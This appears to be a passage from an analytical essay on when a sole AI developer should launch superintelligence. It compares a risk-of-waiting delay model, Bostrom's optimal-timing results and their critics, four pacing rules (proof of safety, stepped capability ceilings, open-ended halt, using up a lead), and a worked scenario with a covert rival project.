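The yearly risk from waiting, b, combines background risk with the dangers of illicit competitors and of the ban collapsing. The AI Futures Project's estimates for its own deal imply yearly chances of about 1 per cent that a covert project succeeds and about 7 per cent that the deal collapses or seriously weakens. Suppose that background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and that one in five covert successes and one in ten collapses would lead to a catastrophe that the sole developer would otherwise have prevented. Then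 b would be 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7, or 1 per cent, and the best delay would be seven years.

If one collapse in four ended in catastrophe, b would be about 2 per cent and the developer should not wait. The best delay therefore depends heavily on what would happen after a collapse, which nobody has measured. It also depends on what governments do in the meantime. If better inspections and a firmer treaty halved b from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the best delay would double to 14 years and the total risk would fall from 17 per cent to 12 per cent.

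b is constant in the model, but it could rise as methods improve, chips accumulate and voters lose patience. If b starts at 0.2 per cent and rises by 0.05 percentage points each year, the best delay falls from 23 years to ten. Safety work may also stall. If research can never remove half of the original 20 per cent risk, the best delay at a constant b of 0.2 per cent is 16 years. If research stops producing anything after year five, there is no reason to wait until year six, even if the developer had planned to.

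### Bostrom's calculation

The delay model includes only catastrophes, not the people who die of ordinary causes while the developer waits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts those deaths but leaves out future generations. He looks for the launch date that would give people now alive the longest expected lives.

He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeded, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would give people a longer expected life unless it had more than a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. This result depends on superintelligence defeating ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the 97 per cent limit would fall to 33 per cent.

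Bostrom then allows for delaying the launch while safety work reduces the risk. His formula resembles the delay model, except that the danger of waiting is each person's own chance of dying, which he sets at 2.5 per cent a year. These are some of the best delays he finds.

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
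| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the starting risk is 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, Bostrom's best delay is eight months. With the same safety progress and b at 0.2 per cent, the delay model gives about 22 years. Most of this difference arises because Bostrom counts ordinary deaths and leaves out future people, so a director who agrees with him about how dangerous AI is could reasonably wait much longer.

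His other assumptions change the results less. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years, because the later centuries of a long life count for less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. Giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch too, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

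A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would instead lengthen the best pause. In one of Bostrom's examples with a starting risk of 80 per cent, the best pause grows from about six years to 18 if death rates fall to the level he expects from superintelligence. A sole developer that used narrow AI to treat ageing could therefore give living people a reason to accept a slower programme.

### Hurry first, then pause

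Bostrom also considers when in development to pause. He expects safety work to go fastest just after an AGI-level system exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use its help. In one example, safety work reduces risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about the first four months, 25 per cent a year for the next 12 months, and 5 per cent a year for the five years after that. A risk of 20 per cent would fall to about 10.5 per cent in the first 16 months, but only to about 8 per cent over the following five years. The best pause in this example is 1.3 years.

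In many of his examples, a developer should reach AGI quickly and then wait, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This supports MacAskill's preference for short, late pauses over ControlAI's 20-year delay.

The advice depends on Bostrom's assumption that catastrophe can happen at launch but not before. If building the system is itself dangerous, the developer would take on much of the risk before the pause had done any good, and hurrying would be a mistake. Before following the advice, a developer would need evidence that it could contain the system for more than a year.

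Bostrom's version with safety tests is more useful for a sole developer because it replaces a fixed date with a policy. The developer tests the system whenever safety work has cut the estimated risk by another fifth, then launches sooner if the system passes and later if it fails. In one example, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk at launch. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the risk from 15 per cent to 11.5 per cent. People benefit on average in both cases, but only if those in charge act on the results.

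### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, whom many living people care about. He doubts that an average person offered a thousand-year life would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent.

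A critic in the discussion of Bostrom's paper pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only living people as a complete moral view, but thinks it might be part of a better one. He also thinks governments behave more as if only living people count than as if everyone who might ever live counts equally. The critic agreed that governments favour the living, but argued that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

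The consent objection is the most relevant to a sole developer, because the developer would be choosing for everyone. Bostrom also notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the simplest version, a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people would therefore be justified if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, so average life expectancy can't be the only test of a good launch date.

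Haggstrom worries more that policymakers will take the calculation literally. Bostrom says the calculation does not by itself support any particular policy. Yet Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised the argument in his newsletter *Import AI 445* as a reason that "we should go for it", while adding that a pause near the end might make sense.

### Four rules for setting the pace

A director can't put reliable figures into either model, so a sole developer would need a rule for deciding when to continue. There are four possible rules, each of which depends on a different measurement. MAGIC would stop until it could prove the next system safe. Plan A's governments would raise a ceiling on capabilities in steps. MIRI would halt progress for an unspecified time. Under the fourth rule, the developer would go only as slowly as its lead allows. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan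 A* lists this among the alternatives as "Burn the Lead".

| Rule | What somebody must measure | Who decides | If the measurement is too hopeful | If it is too gloomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop until safety is proved (MAGIC) | Whether the proof covers the real system | The developer | It confidently builds a dangerous system | It never moves on |
| Raise a ceiling in steps (Plan A) | What systems can do, and whether controls can hold them | America and China, through a joint body | The ceiling rises too far for the controls | The benefits come late and support weakens |
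| Halt for an unspecified time (MIRI) | Whether anyone is cheating, and whether restarting is safe | Member governments | A covert project wins, or work restarts too early | The halt becomes permanent |
| Use up the lead | How far behind the nearest rival is | The developer, using intelligence reports | A rival overtakes it | It gives up safety work it had time to do |

MAGIC's rule ignores the danger of waiting. In the delay model, with k at 10 and b at 0.5 per cent, reducing the transition risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent would take 53 years. Waiting that long would add a risk of about 26 per cent, so the developer would do better to build on the first day. A real proof might arrive sooner and remove the risk all at once, but a developer that refuses to settle for any smaller improvement is betting that this will happen.

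Such a developer might also keep postponing a launch that its own evidence supported. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. He argues that competition would normally prevent endless delay, but that a single dominant developer or an international body free to choose its own timing might have no competitors. A new director could also find new reasons to wait. Requiring the developer to give its reasons at each review would help, if outsiders could challenge them.

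A halt without a fixed end has a similar problem, although MIRI intends the freedom to wait as part of the halt's purpose. Bostrom notes that under a strictly enforced worldwide ban, AI development could not continue anywhere else if governments waited too long. He also expects that a ban would be harder to lift if it grew out of popular hostility to AI than if it were adopted for technical reasons. In MIRI's defence, governments can later end a halt that has gone on too long, but they cannot undo the loss of control over a superintelligence.

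Going only as slowly as the lead allows avoids an indefinite wait. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive when a company does it voluntarily, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up and no government has to enforce it. However, he thinks any company's lead is currently a few months. A sole developer protected by a ban might have several years, but the ban would need enforcement.

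The rule of using up the lead sets no standard for how safe the system must be. A developer following it would go ahead when the lead ran out, even if the transition risk were still 60 per cent. If the developer had no known rival, the rule would give it no reason ever to finish. The lead is more useful as a warning of how much time is left than as a reason to build.

Plan A bases its ceiling on both the system's safety and the danger of waiting, and a developer can test its controls at each level before trying the next. But setting a ceiling takes more judgement than simply stopping. A critic of the AI Futures Project sees little reason to expect countries to decide wisely when they settle decisions by bargaining power. A sole developer would not need rival governments to raise their ceilings at the same time, but it would have to keep its own engineers from setting the limit on their own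 work.

A stepped ceiling is probably the best of the four for ordinary use, because it can turn into a halt if the tests go badly. This advantage depends on the steps being small. If the next system could jump from the level of an ordinary researcher to far beyond any human, tests on the current one would give little warning.

### The argument for a middle pace

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander argues for going as fast as possible without compromising on safety. Going too fast risks misaligned AI or social upheaval. Among the dangers of going too slowly, he ranks the collapse of the deal first, a covert project second and the falling cost of training a dangerous system third. He thinks the growing risk of other catastrophes allows a somewhat longer delay than these three do, but still one of decades, not centuries.

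All four dangers are part of b in the delay model, and b rises over time as technology improves. The argument is convincing against a 100-year delay, but it doesn't show that 2040 is a better date than 2035 or 2050. The best date depends on how quickly alignment research reduces the danger, which is the least certain figure in the calculation. The AI Futures Project asked Alexander to stress that its dates are provisional and that it would recommend going slower or faster if the evidence changed.

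The best pace could also change during the programme. The delay model supports Alexander's view that the developer could safely delay superintelligence much longer once people trusted aligned AI systems to keep the peace. With r still at 20 per cent and k at ten years, reducing b to 0.02 per cent would lengthen the best delay to 46 years.

Alexander hopes that a middle pace will also please people who want faster progress, because Plan A forecasts more economic growth than most of them expect. He admits this is a coincidence, which is some reason for suspicion. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, considers the economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan could survive much slower growth. The safety argument for the plan does not depend on those forecasts, but some of the plan's political support might.

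### Still too fast

Soares thinks that people working on alignment with AI's help will probably reach wrong answers. He thinks the evidence will likely show that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, but that people will press on regardless. If he is right, ten years with AI at the level of top human experts could give them false confidence. This gives a sole developer a reason to decide before the work begins which results would make it stop.

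Other critics want more time. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the scenario preferred either a halt of more than 25 years or tight compute limits that let methods improve slowly. The contributor thought the limits alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Mowshowitz would also prefer a slower handover to AI than the scenario describes, if possible, and reports that its makers would too. His disagreement with the critics is therefore largely about what governments can sustain.

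Another participant put the chance of extinction, or of losing any real human control of the future, at 98 per cent if the leading companies continue much as they have. With r at 98 per cent, k at 10 and b at 0.5 per cent, the best delay is 30 years. If safety work is three times slower, with k at 30, the best delay is 56 years. Pessimism about how quickly research can help therefore affects the best delay nearly as much as pessimism about the danger.

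### Already too slow

Some critics don't think there is much danger to reduce. The journalist Timothy Lee finds Plan A implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Mowshowitz accepts that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan. In the delay model, with k at 10 and b at 0.5 per cent, a transition risk of 5 per cent or less justifies no delay.

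*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the EA Forum, objects to imposing great losses on people in the coming decades for calculated benefits over a billion years. Hardly anyone would accept such reasoning about a war or a medical procedure, because nobody can predict consequences so far ahead. This is a good objection to defending delay with speculative forecasts about the distant future, but it is weaker against delaying to prevent extinction, since it is predictable that an extinct humanity will have no descendants. The delay model also needs no forecast beyond the developer's own programme. Somebody who cared only about people alive today could still want to wait several years if the risk was high and research was reducing it quickly.

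### A rival two years behind

Suppose the sole developer could build a superintelligence now with a transition risk of 20 per cent. With k at 10 and b at 0.5 per cent, the developer plans to wait 14 years. An intelligence agency then reports a 50 per cent chance that a covert project exists. If the project exists, it is two years behind and will build its own system as soon as it can. Suppose the rival's system would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the developer could prevent that catastrophe by building first.

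| What the developer does | Total risk if the rival is real and nobody stops it | Total risk if there is no rival |
|---|---|---|
| Builds now | 20% | 20% |
| Builds just before the two years are up | 17% | 17% |
| Keeps to its 14-year plan | 51% | 12% |

If nobody can stop the rival project, keeping to the plan gives an average risk of about 31 per cent, much higher than building in two years. Keeping to the plan is better only if the chance that the rival project exists and nobody stops it is below about 14 per cent. Since the report gives an even chance that the project exists, governments would need at least a 72 per cent chance of stopping it if it does.

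Under MAGIC's rule, the developer would not build, because the existence of a rival doesn't prove a system safe. The developer would have to rely on governments to find and close the covert project. This is the gamble in the bottom row of the table, but possibly a worse one, because proving safety might take more than 14 years.

MIRI's halt would also continue while member governments tried to shut the project down, and no lawful developer would be preparing to build first. If present methods make disaster almost certain, as MIRI's researchers believe, this is no loss, because building first would only make it happen sooner. But if the figures in the table are right, the halt would rule out the safest response to a rival that nobody can stop.

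Under a stepped ceiling, the developer would approach superintelligence one level at a time. It could move to the next level early if tests showed its controls would hold, and use the stronger system to help inspectors and speed up alignment research. Governments would meanwhile have to agree on whether the evidence justified punishing anyone. The critic of Plan A fears that disputes over this would become "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

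A developer using up its lead would spend most of the two years on safety work and then build, even if it still didn't know whether the rival was real. It would have little margin for error. Suppose the rival is certain to exist and there is a one-in-four chance that it is only one year behind. Waiting the full two years would then give a total risk of 26 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for building just before the first year ends and 20 per cent for building immediately. The developer can safely use only the part of its lead that it is reasonably sure of, and it must allow time to build the system.

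After the report, the developer could put off its decision until a set date well before the rival could finish. In the meantime, it could continue its safety work and ask governments to put every available inspector on the case. Suppose investigators have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out the rival project or stopping it in time. If the developer would return to its original plan after they succeeded, but build just before the two years were up if they failed, the average risk is 13 per cent.

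Anyone who wants the pause to end has a motive to exaggerate reports of a rival. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles and argued for building more of their own. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped reduce the official American estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. A sole developer should therefore have independent analysts check any report of a rival, and the analysts' pay and promotion should not depend on whether the developer ends the pause.
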